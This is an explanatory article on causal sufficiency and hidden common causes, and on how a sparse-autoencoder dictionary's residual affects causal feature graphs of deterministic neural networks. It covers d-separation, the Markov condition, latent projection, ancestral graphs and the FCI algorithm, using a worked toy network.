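# Causal sufficiency and hidden common causes in deterministic neural networks: what role does a dictionary's residual play?

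## What are causal graphs, dictionary features and residuals?

A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables and arrows stand for direct effects of one variable on another. The biologist Sewall Wright developed the method in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), and computer scientists, economists, epidemiologists and philosophers have since added to it. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs, have begun to draw causal graphs of the networks themselves. The nodes are usually features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that a learning algorithm has found and that often match something a person can name.

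A dictionary is a learned set of such directions, and no dictionary in use accounts for all of the activity it describes. On nearly every input some activity is left over, and this residual still feeds into the later layers. A graph whose nodes are all features omits it. Statisticians have long known that variables missing from a causal graph can invalidate the conclusions people draw from it, and that different kinds of missing variable cause different kinds of error.

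### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that gives its value from the values of its direct causes, and some variation that enters from outside. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. Gas level equals gas connection times knob setting, flame equals gas level times igniter, and how well the meat cooks equals flame times whether there is meat on the grill. Gas level, flame and how well the meat cooks are endogenous, which means that the model determines their values. The gas connection, knob setting, igniter and presence of meat are exogenous, which means that their values come from outside the model. Once the exogenous values are fixed, the equations determine the values of the endogenous variables. A probability distribution over the exogenous variables therefore produces, through the equations, a distribution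 over the endogenous ones.

The graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation. If no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the model includes. For example, an arrow from knob to flame would be correct in a model that did not include the gas level.

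The equations also distinguish observing a value from setting it, which ordinary statistics does not. Seeing a low flame is evidence that the knob is at low, but producing a low flame with kerosene and a match tells you nothing about the knob. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting the flame to 1 is usually written do(flame = 1). With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat. Under do(flame = 1), the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3, because the change travels only in the direction of the arrows.

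### From graphs to independences

Most of the theory builds on three small arrangements of variables. In a chain, such as knob → gas level → flame, the two ends vary together, but once the gas level is known, the knob gives no further information about the flame. In a fork, such as flame ← gas level → pressure gauge, the flame and gauge rise and fall together because they share a cause, although neither affects the other. This association also disappears among cases with the same gas level. In a collider, such as gas level → flame ← igniter, the two causes are independent if people press the igniter without regard to the gas. Among cases with no flame, however, they become dependent: if the gas is on and there is no flame, nobody pressed the igniter.

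The general rule is d-separation. A path is any sequence of adjacent arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. Z d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them.

The causal Markov condition connects this rule to data. Under this condition, X and Y are independent given Z whenever Z d-separates them in the graph. For DAGs, this is equivalent to saying that each variable, given its parents, is independent of everything except its own descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma that the condition holds when every endogenous variable is a function of its parents and one exogenous term of its own, and these terms are independent of each other. Each such term is called an "error variable" and represents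 all the causes that the model omits. The name is confusing here because interpretability researchers also use a dictionary's "error" to mean a vector that they can compute exactly.

The Markov condition implies independences but never dependences. Its converse, faithfulness, is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness can fail when the effects along two routes from one variable to another cancel exactly. In linear models, the parameter values that cause such failures form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn parameters would almost never produce one. The encyclopedia therefore treats faithfulness as a methodological preference for graphs that explain an independence over graphs that merely permit it.

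Under both assumptions, a researcher can infer some causal structure from observations alone. If X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y, the graph could be a chain in either direction or a fork, since all three imply the same independences. If X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y, and Y depends on both, only the collider X → Y ← Z fits, assuming no common cause has been left out.

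### A forward pass as a causal model

After training, a network's weights are fixed, and one run from input to output (a forward pass) is a sequence of functions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2), where X is a random input, H1 and H2 are hidden layers and Y is the output. This is a structural causal model in which the hidden layers and the output are endogenous, the input is exogenous, and the network adds no randomness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also treats a network as a structural causal model and counts the input distribution as part of it, so the same weights would give one model with arithmetic prompts and another with photographs from one domain. Every correlation between two internal quantities therefore comes from the inputs by way of the functions, and changing the input distribution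 can change the correlations even when the functions stay the same.

In a language model the basic internal quantity is the activation, the vector that the network holds at one layer and one token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). Interventions on activations are easy to carry out, which is a luxury that epidemiologists do not have. Patching means setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and running the rest of the computation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their metric m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". To measure how much an internal quantity h matters, they take its value from the plural run, insert it into the singular run, and compute

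m(singular | do(h = h_plural)) − m(singular).

A large result means that h has a strong influence on the choice of verb for this pair of inputs.

Observing a network's activations is not enough to show what they cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a model that refuses some requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, an observer can decode refusal from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily cause the refusal, since something in an earlier layer might affect both. Patching can also create combinations of values that no input produces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Without patching, A and B always agree, so A = 1 and B = 0 is never observed. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 creates this combination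 and changes the output to 1.

### Dictionaries and residuals

Single neurons make poor nodes for a causal graph because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions. It computes a list of coefficients f = Enc(x) from an activation x, typically with a linear map followed by a function that sets negative values to zero. It then reconstructs x as Df + b, where the columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions and b is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared distance between x and its reconstruction while keeping most coefficients at zero on any one input. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions.

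The residual is the vector that the reconstruction misses:

r = x − Df − b.

It follows that x = Df + b + r exactly, on every input. Because r is a function of x, and x is a function of the input, r is not random once the input is fixed.

Residuals in practice are too large to ignore. Marks and colleagues report that theirs held 1 to 15 percent of the variance of the activations in Pythia-70M, a small language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for larger models. Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fitted curve puts the unexplained share at 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of directions. This gives about 31 percent for 16,000 directions and 22 percent for a million, and the curve flattens out near 19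 percent. That floor is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating it as a proven limit on every method. Still, a wider dictionary of the same type seems unlikely to eliminate the residual. Residuals also contain structure. In regressions reported in the same survey, a linear function of the activation predicted part of the residual, with an average R² per coordinate between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary.

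A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train transcoders on a transformer's MLP sublayers, which process each token position separately. Each transcoder receives a sublayer's input and is trained to reproduce its output, so it approximates a computation, while a sparse autoencoder only re-describes a vector. The transcoder's residual is the sublayer's true output minus the transcoder's output. Transcoders also make direct connections between features simple. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one at the same position is the earlier feature's coefficient times a number that depends only on the weights.

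A feature graph is a causal graph whose nodes are dictionary features. The best-known kind is the attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). For a prompt that calls for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph has paths from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the individual letters, to the output "DAG". An attribution graph describes a single prompt, whereas independence is defined over a distribution of inputs. Some feature graphs, including attribution graphs, also have nodes for the residuals, called error nodes, while others contain only features.

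Patching also applies to features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets a feature's coefficient to zero, multiplies the change in the coefficients by the dictionary's directions, and adds the result to the output of the MLP sublayer. This changes Df at that site and leaves r unchanged.

### The example network

A network small enough to work out by hand shows the difficulty. It has two independent inputs, u and v, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Layer 1 is the vector (u, cu + v), where c is a constant, 0.5 unless stated otherwise. The dictionary has b = 0 and one direction, (1, 0), whose coefficient is the first coordinate of layer 1. The single feature is therefore a = u, the reconstruction is (u, 0), and the residual is (0, cu + v). Only the second coordinate of the residual can be nonzero, so r denotes that coordinate, with r = cu + v. Layer 2 has two outputs, y1 = a + r and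 y2 = r, and both count as measured features.

The network is unrealistic in two ways, neither of which affects the logic. Its coefficient can be negative, which most sparse autoencoders do not allow, and its residual accounts for 1.25 of the 2.25 units of variance in layer 1, or 56 percent, well above the published figures. The arithmetic would be the same for a transcoder that computed *a* from the inputs and had layer 1 as its target.

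The full graph has six arrows: u → a, u → r, v → r, a → y1, r → y1 and r → y2. On the input u = v = 1, the values are a = 1, r = 1.5, y1 = 2.5 and y2 = 1.5. The table compares this run with two others, one on a different input and one on the same input with the value of feature a patched to 2.

| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 2, v = 1 | u = 1, v = 1, with do(a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| r | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
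| y1 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| y2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the second and third runs, a has the same value, 2, and everything else differs. Raising a by 1 through the input raises y1 by 1.5 and y2 by 0.5, while raising a by 1 with a patch raises y1 by 1 and leaves y2 unchanged. The same gap appears over the whole input distribution, where regressing y1 and y2 on a gives slopes of 1 + c and c, although the true effects are 1 and 0. The gap comes from the path a ← u → r → y2, which is open under the rule of d-separation because it contains no collider.

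The size of the gap depends on c. At c = 0 the residual is v, which is independent of a, so observation and patching agree. At c = −1 the two routes from u to y1 cancel, leaving y1 = v. This violates faithfulness, because the feature a is independent of y1 in the data even though patching a still moves y1 one for one.

A graph made only of features leaves out r and keeps a, y1 and y2. The omitted r may be a hidden common cause, because both y1 and y2 depend on it. It could also be an omitted mediator, because it lies between u and layer 2. Or it may be neither, because it exists only relative to a dictionary, as the remainder of a subtraction. The classification determines whether a, y1 and y2 are causally sufficient. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines causal sufficiency as the assumption that all common causes of the measured variables are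 themselves observed.

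## What does causal sufficiency require, and can a deterministic network satisfy it?

*Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, defines a set of variables V as causally sufficient for a population if and only if every common cause of two or more variables in V either is in V or "has the same value for all units in the population". The usual short definition, that the measured variables include all of their common causes, omits the exception for common causes that do not vary across the population. A unit is a single case, such as one person in a survey or one input to a network. A common cause of Y and Z is a variable that affects each of them by some route that does not pass through the other. In the chain X → Y → Z, X is not a common cause of Y and Z because it affects Z only through Y.

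The clause about constant values is needed because a cause that never varies cannot make its effects vary together. Spirtes and colleagues discuss an example that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1903. Suppose that half of all fathers and half of all sons have some attribute, that 10 percent of mothers and daughters have it, and that nobody inherits it. The parent's attribute is independent of the child's among fathers and sons, and also among mothers and daughters. But in an equal mixture of the two records, 43 percent of children whose parent has the attribute have it too, compared with 30 percent of children overall. The parent's and child's attributes are a causally sufficient set for either record alone, where sex is constant, but not for the mixture, where sex varies and is an omitted common cause.

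More precisely, according to a footnote to the definition, the joint distribution of V must be the same at every value of the omitted cause that occurs in the population. A constant cause meets this requirement trivially because only one of its values occurs.

### What a sufficient set can leave out

Causal sufficiency is a property of a set of variables in a population, so a network as such is neither causally sufficient nor insufficient. Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, distinguishes sufficiency from the completeness of a graph. In his example, intelligence is the common cause of four test scores. The graph of all five variables omits no common cause, and it implies that any two scores are independent given intelligence. But intelligence can't be measured directly, and the four scores alone are not causally sufficient. All six implied independences involve the unmeasured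 variable, so none can be observed in the data.

A causally sufficient set of variables doesn't have to include every cause. Scheines draws a graph of smoking, yellowed fingers and lung cancer that leaves out asbestos, which affects only the cancer, and damage to the lining of the bronchi, which may be a step between smoking and cancer. These omissions don't make the graph wrong, but omitting a gene that affected both smoking and cancer would.

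In the example network, feature a mediates between u and y1. Removing a from the set {u, v, a, r, y1, y2} changes the equation y1 = a + r to y1 = u + r, and a single arrow from u to y1 replaces the two that went through a. The five remaining variables are still causally sufficient because a had only one measured effect. A mediator with two measured effects is also a common cause of them, which is partly why the residual is hard to classify.

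Whether V is causally sufficient can also depend on how the definition treats remote causes. Suppose V contains the whole of layer 1 as one variable, together with y1 and y2, but not the input. The input affects both y1 and y2, and neither of these affects the other, so on a literal reading of the original definition V omits a common cause. But the input affects y1 and y2 only through layer 1, which is in V. Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, instead defines V as causally sufficient if no variable C outside V is a direct cause of more than one variable in V, relative to the set consisting of V and C. By this definition V is sufficient, because the input is a direct cause of layer 1 alone. The later definition suits networks better, since everything in a network has some remote cause in common.

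### The Markov theorem for deterministic systems

Spirtes states the causal Markov condition only for causally sufficient sets. The main mathematical argument for the condition is a theorem about deterministic systems. An acyclic system satisfies the condition if every endogenous variable is a function of its parents and the exogenous variables are jointly independent. Joint independence means that any two non-overlapping groups of exogenous variables are independent, which is a stronger requirement than pairwise independence.

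Drouet's proof, in *Is determinism more favorable than indeterminism for the causal Markov condition?*, treats endogenous and exogenous variables separately. The values of an endogenous variable's parents fix its value, and a quantity with a fixed value is independent of everything. In the example network, once a = 1 and r = 1.5, y1 has to be 2.5, and no further information about u, v or y2 can change that. An exogenous variable has no parents, so the causal Markov condition requires it to be independent of all its non-descendants without any conditioning. Each non-descendant is a function of the other exogenous variables, which are independent of this one by assumption. For instance, a is not a descendant of v, and it is independent of v because it is a function of u, which is independent of v.

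In a deterministic system, therefore, the independences for endogenous variables hold automatically, and only the assumption about the exogenous variables can be false. Spirtes and colleagues describe this assumption as partly a substantive claim, that statistical dependence comes from causal connection, and partly a convention about how to draw graphs. If the exogenous variables in a graph depend on each other, they conclude that the graph is incomplete, because either some of these variables cause others or the graph omits a common cause that varies.

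Few systems outside engineering look deterministic, because researchers rarely measure every cause. Spirtes and colleagues call systems that look random only for this reason "pseudo-indeterministic." Their example is an electrical AND gate, whose output X3 carries current only if both inputs, X1 and X2, do. X1 has current half the time and X2 has it 40 percent of the time, independently. To an observer who cannot see X2, the gate seems random, because X3 is on in only 40 percent of the trials in which X1 is on. Measuring X2 as well removes the apparent randomness.

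The technical definition also requires that no measured variable cause a hidden one and that no hidden variable be a common cause of two measured ones. If the exogenous variables of the enlarged system are also independent, the hidden causes act as the independent error variables of Pearl and Verma's theorem, and the measured variables satisfy the Markov condition. Social scientists usually assume that their equations describe systems of this kind.

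The example network is pseudo-indeterministic if c = 0 and only a and y1 are measured. The residual is then independent of a and affects only one measured variable, so y1 appears to equal a plus noise. If y2 is also measured, the network is no longer pseudo-indeterministic, because the residual affects both y1 and y2.

The theorem's importance depends on whether one thinks the world is deterministic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Judea Pearl believes that macroscopic systems are deterministic, and he treats the causal Markov condition as a mathematical result about models that include enough of their variables. Spirtes and colleagues treat it more as an empirical assumption. They defend it partly by noting that randomized trials rely on a special case of it. If treatment and recovery could be correlated without any causal connection after random assignment, we could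 learn nothing from a trial. This disagreement hardly matters for a trained network, because anyone with the weights can write down the functions it computes.

### Does the condition need determinism?

In 2005 the philosopher Daniel Steel argued that the theorem does not need its determinism clause. His example is a "quantum car", which starts with an irreducible probability of 0.85 when someone turns the key. Let X1 be 1 if someone turns the key and X2 be 1 if the car starts. Steel writes X2 = U2 · X1, where U2 equals 1 with probability 0.85 and represents the chance itself, not a hidden part of the engine. X2 is then a function of X1 and U2, so the deterministic proof applies. Steel concluded that any acyclic system with jointly independent exogenous variables satisfies the condition, whether or not it is deterministic.

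Drouet accepts Steel's mathematics but rejects this conclusion. In standard usage, she argues, an exogenous variable is an observable aspect of the system that has no causes within the system. U2 isn't one, since it represents how a probabilistic cause produces its effect. Under the standard definition, Steel's general claim is false, as Drouet shows with an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. A factory produces a chemical on 80 percent of the days it operates, and it emits a pollutant whenever it produces the chemical. The only exogenous variable is whether the factory operates, so joint independence holds trivially. Given that the factory operates, chemical and pollutant occur together with probability 0.8. The Markov condition requires operating to screen them off from each other, which would make that probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

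Drouet's objection is partly about terminology, but the terminology matters in the factory example because the chemical and the pollutant depend on the same chance event, and no variable in the set represents it. Giving each effect its own independent chance term would misdescribe the factory. Schurz (2016) likewise treats indeterministic decay as the major counterexample to the principle that common causes screen off their effects.

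According to Drouet, determinism does help in one narrow sense. Suppose two systems differ only in that some causes in one act by chance. The chancy system needs extra terms to represent this, and those terms must meet their own independence requirements. Whenever the chancy system meets the sufficient condition for the theorem, the deterministic system does too, but the deterministic system can meet it when the chancy one doesn't.

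A network's forward pass is the more favorable case because it has no chance terms. In a language model, randomness usually enters only afterwards, when a program samples the next token from the output probabilities. If the Markov condition fails among a network's internal quantities, the failure must therefore come from the distribution of inputs or the choice of variables.

### All activations and the whole input

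The most inclusive set contains the whole input as one variable, every activation, and any intermediate quantities that feed more than one activation. This set is causally sufficient because the network computes every other variable in the set from the input, and nothing outside the set directly affects two of its members. The input is the only exogenous variable, so the independence assumption cannot fail, and the Markov theorem applies for any distribution of inputs. The words of a prompt can depend on each other in any way, because that dependence is within a single variable.

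The resulting graph correctly predicts the effect of any patch, but it is of limited use for discovery because anyone who knows all the functions can run the network instead.

Statistical evidence from such a set is less informative than it may seem. Every internal quantity is a function of the input, so the input is a common cause of any two quantities that do not lie on a single chain. Epidemiologists normally handle a common cause by comparing cases in which it has the same value. If they suspect that age confounds the effect of a drug, they compare patients of the same age who did and did not take the drug. This works because people of the same age still differ, whereas two runs of a deterministic network on the same input are identical. In the example network, fixing u and v also fixes a, r, y1 and y2, so all covariances are zero, including the one between a and y1, even though a is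 a direct cause of y1.

Conditioning on only part of the input leaves some variation. With u fixed and v free, a is constant, while y1 and y2 each have variance 1 and are perfectly correlated. This correlation comes from v, the kind of common cause that conditioning was supposed to remove. Conditioning on the whole input removes all such correlations, but also every dependence that reflects an effect of one internal quantity on another. It also creates independences that the graph does not imply, which violates faithfulness. To study how a affects y1 with the input held fixed, a researcher has to patch a.

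### The input as separate tokens

A graph that treats the whole prompt as one variable cannot show which word affected what. The natural alternative gives each token its own node. The tokens are then the exogenous variables, and in ordinary text they depend on each other. Both explanations that Spirtes and colleagues offer for dependent exogenous variables apply here. A writer chooses each word partly because of the words before it, and a document's topic and language affect all of its words. If the graph has no arrows between tokens and no node for the topic, the set of variables is not causally sufficient.

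The example network is a case of this kind if u and v have a correlation of 0.6, as neighboring tokens might. If c = 0, u has no effect on r, and the graph implies by d-separation that a and y2 are independent. But regressing y2 on a gives a slope of 0.6, even though the true effect is still 0. The network's functions are correct, so the error comes entirely from the correlation between the inputs.

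Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, discusses the same problem for deterministic systems that develop over time. The variables at the first time step may depend on each other because of an earlier cause that the model omits. One remedy he mentions is to wait until the initial conditions no longer have any effect, which works for some systems that receive fresh noise at every step. It does not suit a forward pass, which receives no fresh noise and is meant to preserve the influence of the input. The other remedy is to draw a double-headed arrow between any two initial variables that share an earlier cause, and to extend d-separation to graphs with such arrows. With these arrows between the tokens, the graph gives correct independences, even though the set is still not causally sufficient.

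A researcher who designs the prompts can also choose each token independently at random. The tokens then have no common cause, and the token graph satisfies the Markov condition. However, most of the prompts will be nonsense, and correlations between internal quantities on nonsense may differ from those on real text. Pooling data can also introduce dependence, as in Yule's example. Tokens that vary independently within a set of English templates and within a set of French ones will usually be dependent in the combined data, because the language of the prompt then varies.

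### Features only

Most feature graphs include far less than the whole network. In the example network, leaving out the input u is enough to make the set {a, y1, y2} causally insufficient, because u affects a directly and affects y1 and y2 through the residual.

The correct direct effects among these three variables give a graph with one arrow, a → y1, and no arrows to or from y2. The variables violate the Markov condition for this graph, which requires y2 to be independent of a and y1. The covariance of a and y2 is 0.5, and y1 and y2 are perfectly correlated once a is fixed. Spirtes and colleagues explicitly do not assume the condition for a set that leaves out common causes, so this failure does not contradict their theory. But a researcher cannot infer the arrows directly from the correlations between features. An algorithm that assumes sufficiency would have to add arrows that do not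 exist in the network to explain the correlation between a and y2.

Adding r to the set does not make it sufficient when c = 0.5. The set {a, r, y1, y2} still omits u, which affects both a and r and gives them a covariance of 0.5. Adding u, or treating a and r as one variable, would make the set sufficient.

Features from the same layer may also be correlated without any common cause in the technical sense. Spirtes considers two particles with independent positions P1 and P2, and defines C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2. When the positions have variance 1, C and D have a correlation of 0.8. Neither causes the other, and the positions do not cause them, because C and D only redescribe the positions at the same moment. Two features that an encoder computes from one activation could be related in this way. The Markov condition can therefore fail even for a set of variables that omits no common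 cause, if the variables are overlapping descriptions of the same thing.

Patching is still valid despite this, because a patch's effects do not depend on which other variables the researcher has recorded. A features-only graph can show these effects accurately, as long as the researcher derives them from interventions or the weights and not from which features are active together.

### A single prompt

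An attribution graph describes one prompt, so the population has only one unit and every omitted cause is constant. Any set of variables, including {a, y1, y2}, is therefore causally sufficient under the clause about constant values. Any set also satisfies the Markov condition.

This is the weakest form of sufficiency. Constants are independent of everything, so on a single prompt a graph with no arrows satisfies the Markov condition as well as the correct graph does. A single-prompt graph therefore has no statistical confounding, but its sufficiency is no evidence that any of its arrows are correct. That evidence must come from the network's functions or from interventions. If a researcher patches a to several values while keeping the prompt fixed, r stays constant and the slope of y1 on a is 1, the correct value.

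In such a graph, an omitted cause acts as a background condition. The gas grill model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has no variable for oxygen, although the flame needs it, and its equations are correct as long as there is enough oxygen. On the input u = 1, v = 1, the residual is 1.5, and the equation y1 = a + 1.5 is correct whatever value we patch into a. On the input u = 2, v = 1, the residual is 2, so the equation from the first input gives y1 = 3.5, but the network computes 4.

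## How do FCI and ancestral graphs allow for variables that were not measured?

Over a distribution of inputs, a set of features is rarely causally sufficient. Epidemiologists and economists have the same problem with their data. One remedy is to add the missing variables to the graph as extra nodes, which works if those variables are known. Otherwise, the search could continue indefinitely, because infinitely many graphs with hidden variables fit the same data. Richardson and Spirtes (2002) add in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models* that conclusions from such models can be very sensitive to assumptions about the hidden variables, and that the data do not always determine the models' parameters. They propose a graph whose nodes are only the measured variables, with a special kind of edge for the effects of hidden ones.

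Their opening example shows what can go wrong without such an edge. A patient receives two treatments in succession, each chosen at random, and doctors record an outcome after each. The patient's unmeasured underlying health affects both outcomes. The first treatment has no effect on the second outcome, and the two are independent in the data. No DAG over the two treatments and two outcomes implies exactly the independences that hold. An analyst who considers only DAGs and respects the order of events will draw a false arrow from the first treatment to the second outcome.

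### Latent projection

Latent projection is a rule for removing unmeasured variables from a graph. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl introduced it in 1990, and *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (Richardson, Evans and colleagues, 2017) defines it precisely. The projection has an arrow X → Y if the original graph has a directed path from X to Y whose intermediate nodes are all unmeasured. It has a two-headed edge X ↔ Y if the original graph has a path between X and Y with arrowheads pointing into both, and every intermediate node is an unmeasured non-collider.

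When a single variable h is hidden, an omitted mediator, X → h → Y, becomes the direct edge X → Y, and an omitted common cause, X ← h → Y, becomes X ↔ Y. If several variables are hidden, we can remove them one at a time, and *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) notes that the order does not matter. Removing one variable may leave a two-headed edge at the next, as in X ↔ h → Y, which also becomes X ↔ Y according to *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025).

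Removing a variable that is both a mediator and a common cause leaves both directed and bidirected edges. In the gas grill, the gas level lies between the knob and the flame, and it also moves the pressure gauge. Removing it leaves knob → flame, knob → gauge and flame ↔ gauge. The residual in the example network has a similar position, between the inputs and the two outputs of layer 2.

M-separation extends d-separation to graphs with two-headed edges. The rule for blocking a path is the same, and a node is a collider if both of its edges on the path have arrowheads at it, including those of two-headed edges. In X → Y ↔ Z, for example, Y is a collider, so X and Z are independent but can become dependent given Y. Richardson and colleagues state that one set of measured variables d-separates two other sets in the original graph if and only if it m-separates them in the latent projection.

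The projection contains both X → Y and X ↔ Y when X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. In the example network with c = 0.5, a and y1 have both edges if only the features are measured, because patching a changes y1 and the input u affects both.

### Ancestral graphs and inducing paths

An ancestral graph is simpler, with at most one edge between any two nodes. X is an ancestor of Y if a directed path leads from X to Y. By definition, an arrowhead at X on an edge between X and Y means that X is not an ancestor of Y. This rules out directed cycles, as well as X ↔ Y together with a directed path from X to Y.

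The full definition also allows undirected edges, which represent selection bias. Selection bias arises when a case's chance of entering the data depends on the variables under study. Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*, give the example of obesity and mortality, which are positively correlated in the general population but could be negatively correlated among hospital patients, because their low weight can be a sign of serious disease. A researcher who studies only the prompts that a model answers correctly may introduce the same kind of bias. Without selection, an ancestral graph needs only → and ↔ edges.

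Some pairs of variables remain dependent whatever measured variables we condition on, even though neither directly affects the other and they share no hidden cause. This can happen in a drug trial where some patients do not follow their instructions. Random assignment affects whether a patient takes the drug, and taking it affects recovery. The patient's general health, which is hidden, affects both taking the drug and recovery. The chain assignment → taking → recovery makes assignment and recovery dependent. Conditioning on taking the drug blocks this chain but opens the path assignment → taking ← health → recovery, on which taking is a collider, so no set of measured variables makes assignment and recovery independent.

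The path through health is an inducing path. On such a path, every measured node between the endpoints is a collider, and every collider is an ancestor of at least one endpoint. An edge between two variables is also an inducing path. Two measured variables are inseparable if and only if an inducing path connects them.

An ancestral graph is maximal if, for every pair of nodes without an edge, some set of other nodes m-separates the pair. The simplest graph that lacks this property is W ↔ X ↔ Y ↔ Z with the additional arrows X → Z and Y → W. There is no edge between W and Z, but no set separates them:

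- Conditioning on nothing, or on X alone, leaves W ← Y ↔ Z open.
- Conditioning on Y alone leaves W ↔ X → Z open.
- Conditioning on both opens W ↔ X ↔ Y ↔ Z.

Adding W ↔ Z makes the graph maximal without changing the independences it implies. Richardson and Spirtes prove that every ancestral graph has exactly one such completion. In a maximal ancestral graph (MAG), every missing edge corresponds to at least one independence.

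*Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs* (Zhang, 2008) describes how to construct a MAG from a DAG with hidden variables. An edge joins two measured variables if there is an inducing path between them. The edge is X → Y if X is an ancestor of Y in the DAG, X ← Y if Y is an ancestor of X, and X ↔ Y if neither is an ancestor of the other.

For the example network with c = 0 and only the features measured, the ancestral graph is a → y1 ↔ y2. The two-headed edge appears because the residual r is an unmeasured common cause of y1 and y2. No edge joins a and y2, because the only path between them, a → y1 ← r → y2, has a collider at y1, and y1 is not an ancestor of a or y2.

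### What an arrow in a MAG means

An arrow X → Y in a MAG means that X affects Y by some causal route and that Y does not affect X. This is weaker than the meaning of an arrow in a DAG in two ways, and the drug trial illustrates both. The trial's MAG has the arrows assignment → taking, taking → recovery and assignment → recovery.

The arrow from assignment to recovery doesn't represent a direct effect, because assignment affects recovery only through taking the drug, which is measured. The arrow from taking the drug to recovery does represent a direct effect, but the MAG doesn't show that health confounds it. Latent projection would show both facts by omitting the arrow from assignment to recovery and adding a two-headed edge between taking the drug and recovery, alongside the arrow.

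Sometimes the other edges in the MAG exclude confounding. Suppose the MAG contains W → X → Y and has no edge between W and Y. If a hidden variable h affected both X and Y, then W → X ← h → Y would be an inducing path, because X is an ancestor of Y, and the MAG would have an edge between W and Y. Since it has none, no such h exists. Zhang calls an arrow "visible" if the surrounding edges exclude confounding in this way or through a longer version of the same argument. He proves that for every invisible arrow, some DAG with the same MAG has a hidden common cause of the two variables the arrow joins.

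The arrow a → y1 in the example network is invisible. It appears in the MAG both when c = 0, where nothing confounds the effect of a on y1, and when c = 0.5, where u confounds it. A reader therefore cannot tell from this arrow alone whether the regression slope of y1 on a is the true effect.

A two-headed edge X ↔ Y means that neither variable affects the other and that some hidden variable affects both. The hidden variable's effect may pass through other measured variables.

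### Partial ancestral graphs

Different MAGs can imply the same independences, just as different DAGs can. If X and Y are the only measured variables and they are dependent, then X → Y, X ← Y and X ↔ Y all fit. A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, represents all the MAGs that imply the same independences. It has the edges that these MAGs share, with a mark at each end of an edge. A tail or an arrowhead means all of these MAGs have that mark there. A circle means some have a tail and others have an arrowhead.

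| Edge in a PAG | Meaning, if there is no selection bias |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X affects Y, directly or indirectly. A hidden common cause may also be present. |
| X ↔ Y | Neither affects the other, and a hidden variable affects both. |
| X o→ Y | Y does not affect X. X may affect Y, a hidden variable may affect both, or both may be true. |
| X o–o Y | The independences do not settle the direction or whether either variable affects the other. |

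### The FCI algorithm

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm infers a PAG from independences in data. Spirtes and colleagues developed it in the 1990s from the earlier PC algorithm, which assumes causal sufficiency.

PC starts with an edge between every pair of variables. For each pair, it searches for a set of other variables that makes the two independent when conditioned on. It tries the empty set first, then larger sets drawn from the variables that still have an edge to one of the pair. If it finds one, it records the set and deletes the edge. PC then examines every triple X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no edge between them. If Z is not in the set that separated X from Y, Z must be a collider, because otherwise the path through Z would have stayed open. PC therefore orients the triple as X → Z ← Y, and further rules orient some of the remaining edges.

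FCI begins the same way, except that every edge starts as o–o and FCI marks only the arrowheads at a collider, as in X o→ Z ←o Y. The circles remain because the independences show that Z affects neither X nor Y, but they don't show whether X or Y affects Z.

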